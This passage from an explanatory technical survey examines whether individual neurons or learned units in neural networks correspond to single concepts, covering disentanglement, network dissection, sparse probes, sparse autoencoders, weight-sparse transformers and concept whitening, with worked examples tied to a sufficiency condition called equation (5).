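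The methods did not even fully achieve independence. Penalties of this kind generally made the sampled latent variables less correlated, but for most methods the means of the encoded distributions became more correlated as the penalty increased. Researchers usually use these means as the representation. The study also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that disentanglement metrics do not always agree. Whittington and colleagues later found that applying a ReLU to the latent means improved β-VAE's disentanglement score on images of simple 3D scenes, which fits their argument about non-negativity.

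### What labels restore

Labels determine the axes for the concepts they cover but leave the rest of the layer ambiguous. In the Gaussian example, a code rotated by an angle θ has a first coordinate of z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, and its correlation with the true lamp brightness is cos θ. If photographs come with brightness labels, a training method can require this correlation to be 1, which leaves only θ = 0. If there are three factors and only one is labeled, the other two can still rotate into each other.

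Non-linear codes leave more ambiguity. For example, the first neuron could hold the labelled brightness z₁, while the second holds bed size z₂ when the lamp is brighter than average and −z₂ when it is dimmer. The second neuron is still Gaussian and independent of the first, and the two together determine the whole room. But recovering the bed size requires reading both neurons, so Equation (5) holds for brightness but not for bed size, which is unlabelled.

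Weaker information can also select the axes. Suppose a researcher has pairs of photographs of the same room, each pair differing in one unknown factor. If lamp brightness changes by δ, the coordinates of a code rotated by θ change by δ cos θ and −δ sin θ. Requiring that only one coordinate change rules out every rotation except multiples of 90 degrees, which swap the axes or reverse their signs. Each neuron then represents a single factor, but a person still has to work out which one. Locatello and colleagues mention earlier methods that used known relations between samples, and note that video often provides such information.

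An extra observed variable can serve the same purpose. Whittington and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Khemakhem and co-authors in which the distribution of the factors depends on such a variable. Suppose each photograph is labeled with the time of day, and lamp brightness has variance 4 at night and 1 by day, while bed size always has variance 1. The 45-degree code is uncorrelated by day but has a covariance of 1.5 at night. Among all rotations, only the original axes, up to order and sign, are uncorrelated at both times.

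All this information determines which direction a concept's neuron should follow, but other neurons in the layer could still encode the same concept. Preventing this requires a separate term in the training objective, or an architecture in which the concept can pass only through its designated neuron.

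## Networks trained without named concepts: what their neurons carry

Nothing in ordinary training ties a concept to a neuron, but researchers have still found neurons that respond to lamps, to French text or to one meaning of the word "bank". Most of these studies tested whether a neuron responds to a concept, and far fewer measured how much of the concept's information lies elsewhere in the layer.

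### Six lamp detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network much like the bedroom classifier. Their network learned from 2.4 million examples to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, with 50% accuracy. The labels named the scenes but not the objects in them.

The researchers first checked which objects the network relied on. They removed one labelled object at a time from a photograph, always the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom photographs, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%.

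They then looked for the objects in individual neurons. For each neuron, they collected the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions responsible, and asked online workers to name what the regions had in common. In a late layer of 256 neurons, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. The number of neurons detecting an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene, and at only 0.54 with how often it appeared.

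Each of the six lamp neurons responded to a particular type of lamp, so none was the lamp neuron that equation (5) requires. Suppose half of all rooms contain a lamp, always one of six equally common types, and each neuron detects its own type perfectly. A neuron that detects only floor lamps then does not fire in five-sixths of the rooms that have lamps. It carries 0.09 bits of information about whether a room has a lamp, compared with 1 bit for the whole layer. Anyone who inspected its top images would still call it an excellent lamp detector, because it never fires without a lamp.

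The mixed neuron that Rudin and colleagues use to illustrate impurity, which responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings, comes from the same 2014 work. In the Mixture layer described earlier, an impure neuron could still be sufficient because each combination of lamp and bed produced a different value. This neuron's value does not distinguish tables from buildings if both produce similar activations. Suppose each appears in 10% of photographs, never together, and the neuron is on for both. The neuron then carries 0.27 bits about dining tables. If the layer as a whole distinguishes the two, the layer carries 0.47 bits about dining tables, and the missing 0.20 must come from other neurons. Impurity of this kind therefore also breaks equation (5).

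### Network dissection and the rotation test

Asking people to label neurons is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it with a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions of each image above the threshold. They then compared the marked regions M with the regions L that people had labelled for a concept:

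IoU = area where M and L overlap / area that M or L covers

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, labelled it only with its best-matching concept, and summarised each layer by the number of different concepts that had a detector.

This standard is generous. Suppose a concept covers 1% of the image area and a neuron's marked regions cover 0.5%. The neuron passes if about 12% of its marked area lies on the concept, even though 94% of the concept's area is unmarked. That is over ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the label is informative, but the neuron is far from sufficient. The single label also hides impurity, since the method would label the dining-table neuron as either tables or buildings. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors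 but not the ranking of networks.

The method is better suited to comparing sets of axes. Earlier work reported that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as single neurons. If so, the neurons' own axes would have no special status, and finding a "lamp neuron" would be an accident of which axes the researcher examined. Bau and colleagues tested this on a 256-neuron layer of AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation Q, replacing the activations r with Qr, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of all the old neurons. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

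The rotated layer holds the same information, because later layers can undo the rotation by multiplying by the transpose of Q. If signal means mutual information, the rotation therefore changes only the left side of equation (5). The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training had concentrated some concepts along the neurons' axes. It doesn't show how much of any concept was outside its detector before the rotation.

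A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. It also tested whether alignment helps a network classify. The researchers froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. Because the difference was only 0.2 percentage points, a designer can't expect training for accuracy to enforce alignment.

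Several training choices did affect it:

- Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, raised accuracy slightly but greatly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily.
- Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more distinct detectors, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.
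- Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors.

The last result is a problem for anyone who wants a neuron for a particular concept, because ordinary training produces neurons for whatever helps with the task, and that may not include the concept.

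### Removing a selective neuron

A neuron can also respond to a class of images without contributing much to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective each neuron was with how much damage its removal did. They measured selectivity as:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They removed a neuron by fixing its activation at zero, then measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

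In a network that read handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed none. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than others. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

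Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective neurons may be unnecessary for good performance, or even harmful. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. They measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog", and note that the results may not hold for features such as fur or ears. Removing one neuron at a time also can't distinguish an unused neuron from one that has a copy elsewhere, as in the Copy layer. They explain that such copies could arise from dropout, a common training method that switches off random neurons, because a network can limit the effect by copying the same information into several neurons.

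This ambiguity matters less for the constraint. If removing a dog neuron leaves the network just as good at recognising dogs, the output can draw on other neurons for information about dogs, whether or not it normally does. The stated intent of equation (5) is to prevent this.

### From one neuron to several in language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven models from the Pythia family for over 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse probes, linear classifiers that can read at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision P, the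 share of its detections that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They varied k from 256 down to 1, which comes close to testing equation (5) for a linear reader. If the score at k = 1 is as high as at k = 256, one neuron provides everything the probe could get from 256. The test doesn't cover exclusivity, because a probe limited to the smallest useful set will leave out a neuron that duplicates one already in the set.

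The clearest single neurons responded to the context of a whole passage. One fired on the word "return" only in code written in the language Go. Others responded to French or to US patent documents. Fixing a French neuron at zero made the model worse at predicting French and barely affected other languages. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model, which had about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which had about 524,000. So a neuron may detect French very well even if a large model predicts French almost as well without it.

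Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to two-word expressions such as "social security" but not to either word in another pair. For 21 such expressions, they found many neurons that seemed nearly perfect, but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases. One fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model could still recognise the expressions by combining these mixed neurons, which is an example of superposition in a real model. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair of tokens the researchers observed. Treated as one designated group, the three neurons would be close to sufficient for the concept, though none was sufficient or pure on its own.

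A concept may score low with one neuron and high with several for other reasons. Neurons for individual sports can jointly identify athletes, just as the six lamp neurons jointly identify lamps. Or a model might represent a living female soccer player with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", each of which could be pure. The athlete concept needs a neuron that combines the sports, but the soccer player concept doesn't need a dedicated neuron.

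A high F1 score can also mislead. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet more than half of its activations were on other text, mostly section headings. The random non-title tokens used to compute the score contained too few headings to lower it. Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to just one thing, since any sample could miss a rare second use.

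In larger models, programming languages and facts about people were concentrated in fewer neurons on average, but parts of speech and two-word expressions hardly changed. Some concepts probably spread across more neurons instead. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### What newer neuron studies add

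The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out when a researcher may conclude that a neuron corresponds to a concept such as "blue". The neuron's activation should be high whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing it should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron that met the first two conditions without exception would be sufficient, because a researcher could tell from its activation alone whether the concept was present. But a second neuron could meet the same conditions, so they don't establish exclusivity.

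Recent experiments have focused on the causal condition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with two meanings in GPT-2, an older language model. For "bank", some neurons responded selectively to the financial sense. Removing them made the model worse at predicting sentences about finance but did not change its predictions for sentences about river banks. Across the words tested, removing sense-selective neurons reduced accuracy at telling the senses apart from 73% to about 65%, while removing neurons that were not sense-selective reduced it by less than one percentage point. The selective neurons clearly contribute, but if guessing gives 50% accuracy, the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing after they were removed.

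Removing neurons selective for a concept can even improve a model's score on that concept. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, the person or thing that acts. Removing these neurons lowered the score for identifying agents by 2.9% and 1.9% in two small models, but raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. The paper attributes this to redundant or interfering representations. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 14.4% may not be reliable, although repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia showed the same general pattern. For neurons selective for expressions of time, the effect was closer to what one would expect, and removing them from larger models lowered the score for time by 4.9%.

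Other work looks for small groups of neurons that span several layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes nine neurons in seven layers that produce the plural ending "-s", nine neurons in nine layers that choose between "there is" and "there are", and seven neurons that copy earlier text. The tests of individual neurons used 100 prompts for each behaviour, selected because the whole group was both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. These tests are good evidence of how a group works on such prompts, but not of how often the model produces the same behaviour without it. Equation (5) fits a group spread over seven layers poorly, because it compares a neuron with a single layer.

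### Looking for better units after training

If a network's neurons do not match concepts, another set of units might. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to find such units in the activations of a finished one. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of units u, then reconstructs x from them:

u = ReLU(Wx + b)
x′ = Du + d

Each column of D is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction, and b and d are biases. In a common version, training minimises:

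‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ uᵢ

The second term penalizes activity, so only a few units are active for any input. D's columns have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller. If the original layer stores many rare features as overlapping directions, the autoencoder is meant to give each direction its own unit.

The original network keeps its shared neurons and ordinary computations, so this is a way to read a layer without constraining it. No unit accounts for what the reconstruction misses, so to apply equation (5) here, the right side has to include the reconstruction error as well as the full list of units.

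Sparse autoencoders often divide a concept among several units, as the scene classifier did with lamps. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this feature splitting in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The concepts were the first letters of words, so the labels were indisputable. The study trained sparse probes on the units and counted a split when letting a probe read one more unit raised its F1 score by more than a set amount. Going from one unit to two raised the score sharply for words beginning with L but hardly changed it for N. Splitting was more common in autoencoders with fewer active units.

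Absorption is harder to notice. A unit seems to represent "begins with L" but stays off for certain L-words, because more specific units carry that information instead. This happens because training penalises total activity. Suppose the layer represents "begins with L" and "is the word lamp" as two perpendicular arrows of length 1, so that its activations for "lamp" are the sum of both. An autoencoder could reconstruct the sum with two units at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. Or it could use a single "lamp" unit that points halfway between the arrows, which reconstructs the sum perfectly at strength √2, or about 1.41, while the letter unit stays off. Every "lamp" begins with L, so the combined unit loses nothing, and training favours it for its lower activity.

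Absorption breaks sufficiency even if every unit looks sensible on its own. Suppose 10% of words begin with L, and a tenth of those have their own absorbing units. A letter unit that fired for every L-word would carry the full 0.47 bits about whether a word begins with L. The unit for "lamp" would carry some of that information too, as any correlated concept does, but it would add nothing once the letter unit's value was known. After absorption, the letter unit carries only 0.39 bits, and the other units supply the remaining 0.08. Someone who read only the letter unit would wrongly conclude that the layer had not encoded the first letter of "lamp".

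*A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser autoencoders. Researchers would normally choose these settings to get more specific units, so pursuing purity can reduce sufficiency.

A related difficulty is that two units active together can express a concept that no single unit holds, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found. In one case, the overlap between two units covered farming terms, but the unit that best matched that description responded to everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

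More recent results suggest that the extra units may not always improve on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers describe its behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. On a standard benchmark of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer. This is encouraging for designers who want to work with neurons, since it suggests that ordinary networks already concentrate some computations in small sets of them, although 100 neurons for one grammatical rule is still far from one neuron per concept.

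### Training with very few connections

Another approach changes the training without naming any concepts. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with all the weights and kept fewer as training went on, until the sparsest models had about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

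The aim was to discourage the model from spreading a concept over many numbers. Layers in a transformer communicate through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, whose positions are called channels. A neuron with few connections can read from or write to only a few channels. If the model spread "inside a quotation" over 50 channels, a neuron that needed the concept would need 50 connections to read all of it.

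The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still reach a fixed loss with everything else frozen at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that had the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task fell sharply.

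Together, these two tests resemble the causal version of equation (5), applied to a group of components and a task. A circuit that passes both is enough to produce the behaviour, and the rest of the model cannot readily replace it. The tests are less strict than the equation because they don't check whether information about the concept is present outside the circuit.

The quotation circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. A second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Although nobody assigned these concepts to neurons, the result looks much like what Rudin and colleagues asked for. The second neuron's activation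 may also reveal whether there is a quotation mark at all, to a reader that ignores its sign. The attention head reads its inputs linearly and can't discard the sign, so it needs the first neuron.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of a circuit for nested lists by predicting when the model would make mistakes. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text, and stores the average in one channel as a measure of depth. An average shrinks when more text is added, so they predicted that the model would treat a nested list as unnested if the list was long enough. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors in the sparse model, as expected from the circuit. Successful predictions like these are better evidence of understanding than a plausible label for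 a neuron, because they could easily have failed.

Some components in the quotation circuit had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. The components at the centre of the circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task used 9 of them. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may be useful to the model, or that their layers, even with thousands of positions, were too narrow. They examined three circuits closely, choosing them because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

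A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights instead of neurons and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse connections simplify the computation, but a neuron at either end of a weight with a clear role is not necessarily sufficient or pure.

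Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. They don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. When the total number of weights was fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

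They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a finished dense model and trained a sparse one along with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Changing the quotation-type channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model's neurons remain as mixed as before, because the translated change generally touches many of them at once.

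## Concept whitening: aligning axes with concepts

Ordinary training aligns some concepts with neurons, but researchers cannot choose which ones. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a method that lets them choose. It replaces one normalisation layer of an image network with a module that removes the correlations between neurons, then rotates the layer's axes until one points towards pictures of lamps, another towards pictures of beds, and so on. In their 2021 survey, which contains equation (5), Rudin and colleagues (including Chen) write that the method can "fully disentangle" a layer for a few chosen concepts, but the experiments support a weaker claim.

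### Centring, decorrelating and rotating

Let z be the list of activations that one photograph produces in a layer. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average and rescales the result to a standard deviation of 1, but the neurons may remain correlated. Whitening removes the correlations too:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ holds the averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, with the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. The new activations have covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, which the condition on W makes equal to the identity matrix I. Every neuron then has a variance of 1, and no two are correlated.

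Infinitely many matrices W meet this condition, as *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes. Whitened data spread equally in all directions, so turning the axes doesn't change the spread along any of them. In symbols, let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, so that QᵀQ = I. The covariance after rotation is:

Qᵀ(WΣWᵀ)Q = QᵀQ = I

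Earlier work used whitening mainly to speed up training and had no use for this freedom. Chen and colleagues use it to place the concepts. The researcher supplies a concept dataset for each of k concepts, and column qⱼ of Q becomes the axis for concept j. The module looks for the Q that solves:

maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term is the average activation of a concept's examples on that concept's axis. The constraint keeps every axis at length 1 and perpendicular to the others, so the module cannot raise the total by lengthening an axis or giving two similar concepts the same axis.

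In most experiments, Chen and colleagues trained three or seven concepts at once. The sixteenth layer of ResNet18, the network they studied most closely, has 512 axes. With seven concepts, the objective depends on only 7 columns of Q. The other 505 only have to be perpendicular to those and to one another.

### Training the network and the rotation in turn

The network learns its main task, such as classifying scenes, with Q fixed. After every 20 batches, Q takes one step on the concept images while everything else stays fixed. An ordinary gradient step would stretch the columns of Q or tilt them out of the perpendicular, so the module uses the Cayley transform:

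Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the negated objective, and η is the step size. Transposing A reverses its sign, so the factor in front of Q is a rotation and Q remains orthogonal.

Chen and colleagues take small steps because problems of this type are intractable in general. For plain averages, though, the alignment step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition) solves directly. But the activations keep changing as the network trains, and each channel in an image network produces a grid of activations that the module has to reduce to one number. Chen and colleagues take the maximum within each small region of the grid and then average the maxima. With this method, the alignment step has no such direct solution.

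Training uses the concept images to rotate the axes, but not to adjust the layers before the module. The network is never trained to recognise the body of a lamp. The lamp axis points towards whatever the layer already computes that is typical of lamp pictures. This use of labels matches the survey's advice.

The effect is visible when the module sits in an early layer, which cannot yet recognise objects. In the second layer of ResNet18, the images that most activated the "aeroplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the images that most activated the "bed" axis had warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "aeroplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but lower in deeper ones. Chen and colleagues describe these colour patterns as characteristics the network has discovered, but the patterns partly reflect how the module summarises a grid. With the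 plain maximum, the "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours instead.

### Accuracy, similarity and AUC

Chen and colleagues added the module to four trained networks that classify scenes from the Places365 collection and trained each for one more pass through the data. The concepts were kinds of object, represented by images cropped from another collection, MS COCO. Accuracy changed most for ResNet18, falling from 54.5% to 53.9%, and two of the other networks improved by 0.2 percentage points. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than 0.5 points. Whitening a layer and aligning a few of its axes therefore takes little extra training and has little effect on accuracy, but the experiments don't show what would happen if all 512 axes were given a concept.

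They next measured how well the module separates concepts. For seven concepts, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of different pictures, then divided the average similarity between pictures of two different concepts by the average similarity between pictures of the same concept. If the ratio for beds and aeroplanes is near 1, the activations for a bed and an aeroplane are, on average, about as similar as those for two beds or two aeroplanes.

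| Sixteenth layer of ResNet18 | Ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.94 |
| With an added loss for classifying the concepts | 0.85 |
| With concept whitening | 0.35 |

The middle row is the evidence for the survey's warning that detecting concepts accurately doesn't separate them. But the ratio doesn't show where a concept is located, because rotating a layer leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Almost any choice of Q would have given the same 0.35, though pooling the grids could make a small difference. The improvement comes from centring and whitening, and the comparison doesn't include a network with both but without the alignment.

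The ratio also doesn't show how much the layer changed overall. The average similarity between different concepts was 0.05 with the module and 0.74 without it. Dividing these by the ratios gives a rough similarity within a concept of 0.14 with the module and 0.79 without it. Two pictures of beds therefore had little in common in the whitened layer beyond a modest shift in the same direction.

A better test of alignment is how well each axis picks out its own concept. Chen and colleagues measured this by AUC, using pictures of the other 79 object types as negative examples. In the sixteenth layer, the AUC was 0.99 for "aeroplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed", compared with 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 in the second layer. Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes generally did better than both the best single neuron in an ordinary network and directions from linear classifiers trained on an ordinary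 network's activations.

The comparison with linear classifiers may make the method look better than it is. Those classifiers learned to tell cropped objects from whole scenes, but they were tested on telling cropped objects from one another. Some of what they had learned, such as what a crop looks like, would have been useless in that test.

The last measure is causal. Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis among the test photographs and divided the resulting loss by the original loss, so a ratio of 1 means the axis contributed nothing. After they shuffled the "aeroplane" axis, the network was worse at recognising airfields but recognised bedrooms about as well as before. This is good evidence that later layers use the axis for its concept. It doesn't explain how those layers combine the concepts into a prediction, which Rudin and colleagues list as an open problem.

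### Whether the other axes lack the concept

Unlike these measures, Equation (5) compares the lamp axis with the whole layer. A high AUC on the lamp axis doesn't rule out a second lamp axis elsewhere. Nor does it show that the axis is pure, although Chen and colleagues call this AUC "purity". The Mixture neuron has an AUC of 1 for lamps, yet it also reveals every bed.

They also show that the axes of the whitened layer are almost uncorrelated on test images, whichever layer they put the module in, and argue that this allows a concept's signal to concentrate on one axis. But whitening makes the axes uncorrelated by construction, wherever the concepts are. The direct test for leakage would probe the other axes for information about the concept. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes this test, though the supplement covers more concepts, more layers and other ways of pooling.

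For a single concept, the design has a stronger guarantee than these tests show. Suppose the concept examples come from the same photographs that the module uses for whitening, and let m be the average of the concept examples in the whitened space. The best axis for the concept points along m. The average of all the photographs is zero, so the average of those without the concept points the opposite way. Every other axis is perpendicular to m, so the average along it is zero both with and without the concept. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe on those other axes can predict the concept better than the best constant guess.

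Whitening provides the other half of the guarantee. When all axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the least-squares prediction of the concept gives them weights proportional to m, so adding the other axes doesn't improve the prediction. For a linear predictor that minimises squared error, the concept's axis therefore holds all the usable information about the concept, and the other axes hold none. LEACE finds the same direction and deletes it, while concept whitening keeps it as an axis.

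The experiments don't meet these assumptions. Whitening used whole scenes, but the concept examples were cropped objects from a different collection. The module also aligned several concepts at once, and their averages need not be perpendicular. The amount of leakage this caused is unknown.

The guarantee also applies only to linear readouts. Suppose a layer consists of the scene classifier's six lamp detectors, under the same assumptions as before. The average lamp picture raises all six neurons equally, so the lamp axis becomes their sum, which perfectly separates rooms with lamps from rooms without them. No single detector could do this. The other five axes register differences between lamp types. They are all 0 in a room without a lamp, and at least one is nonzero in a room with one. A linear probe cannot use this difference because the positive and negative values cancel across the types.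 Later layers with ReLU can, so the five axes still carry a full bit of information about whether a room has a lamp.

ResNet18 also has skip connections, so a module inside one of its blocks cannot constrain everything that later layers receive.

An independent benchmark by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues scored concept whitening twice, once with each channel reduced to a single number and once with each channel's full grid of activations. The second test is stricter because later layers receive the whole grid. From their comparison of methods, they concluded that concept labels alone may not be enough to produce pure representations. Their niche score may not be a reliable measure of leakage, since *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that the score tended to fall where leakage rose.

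The evidence is therefore not enough to support full disentanglement as a claim about equation (5). Chen and colleagues criticised earlier work on single neurons because such neurons "do not provably contain the network's full information about the concepts", but nobody has shown that their own axes contain all of that information either.

### Beds and lamps with a correlation of 0.8

Correlated concepts cause a problem that better training cannot remove. Let x₁ and x₂ be the lamp and bed concepts, each rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the layer holds exactly these two numbers. Their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference a variance of 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. Rescaling them gives one pair of white axes:

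u = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6
v = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.4

Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives the axes that treat lamps and beds alike:

lamp axis = (u + v)/√2 = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂
bed axis = (u − v)/√2 = 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁

The lamp axis has a correlation of (1.8/√3.6 + 0.2/√0.4)/√2 = 0.894 with lamps and (1.8/√3.6 − 0.2/√0.4)/√2 = 0.447 with beds. Adding each axis's correlation with its own concept gives a total that no further rotation can increase, because turning the axes by an angle θ multiplies it by cos θ. The axes could be rotated to give the lamp axis a correlation of 1 with lamps, but the bed axis would then have a correlation of only 0.6 with beds.

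Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that a linear reader can explain. The lamp axis explains 80% of the variation in lamps, and the whole layer explains 100%, so equation (5) fails. The bed axis explains the other 20%. Before whitening, the lamp neuron alone explained 100%.

The Correlation layer from the earlier examples has exactly this correlation. Whitening turns it into the following readings:

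| Room | Share of rooms | Lamp axis | Bed axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and bed | 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Lamp only | 5% | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Bed only | 5% | −2.24 | 2.24 |

This layer would pass the tests that Chen and colleagues used. The axes are uncorrelated, and the lamp axis has a perfect AUC for lamps because every room with a lamp has a positive reading. Yet the bed axis has an AUC of 0.81 for lamps. Its four readings are all different, so its exact value shows whether there is a lamp, which is a full bit of information. The original bed neuron carried only 0.53 bits about lamps, due to the correlation between the concepts, so the other 0.47 bits are new.

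Whitening reduced leakage here for a linear reader but increased it for a reader that isn't restricted to linear functions. A linear reader can now explain 20% of the variation in lamps from the bed axis, down from 64%. Whitening also made the layer harder to edit by hand, because raising the lamp axis by one unit and leaving the bed axis alone now raises the lamp signal by 0.894 and the bed signal by 0.447.

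The damage is small when correlations are weak. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.3, each axis has a correlation of 0.988 with its own concept and 0.152 with the other. The damage grows with the number of related concepts. If seven concepts all had correlations of 0.8 with one another, each of the best symmetric axes would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its own concept.

Chen and colleagues recognised that complete decorrelation might be too strict for concepts such as aeroplanes and sky. They proposed sorting concepts into general topics that are uncorrelated with one another, and giving each topic several neurons that may be correlated. The covariance matrix would then be block diagonal instead of the identity, and perpendicular subspaces would replace the perpendicular axes. Lamps and beds, for example, could share a "bedroom furniture" subspace and still each have a dedicated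 neuron.

They left this for future work. One drawback is that Equation (5) would apply to the subspace as a whole, so separating lamps from beds inside it would need some other constraint. The topics may also be hard to keep apart. Sky appears with aeroplanes, but also with boats and mountains, and each such link would pull another concept into the same topic.

### Perpendicular directions without whitening

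Perpendicular directions in an ordinary layer can give correlated readings. If the layer has covariance matrix Σ, the readings along two directions a and b have covariance aᵀΣb, which can be nonzero even when a and b are perpendicular. Whitening turns Σ into the identity, so perpendicular directions then give uncorrelated readings.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, require only perpendicular directions. They work on a finished network and leave its weights alone. For each concept, they start with the direction in which the average activation shifts when the concept is present. Concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities, get similar directions. To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues minimise:

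L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

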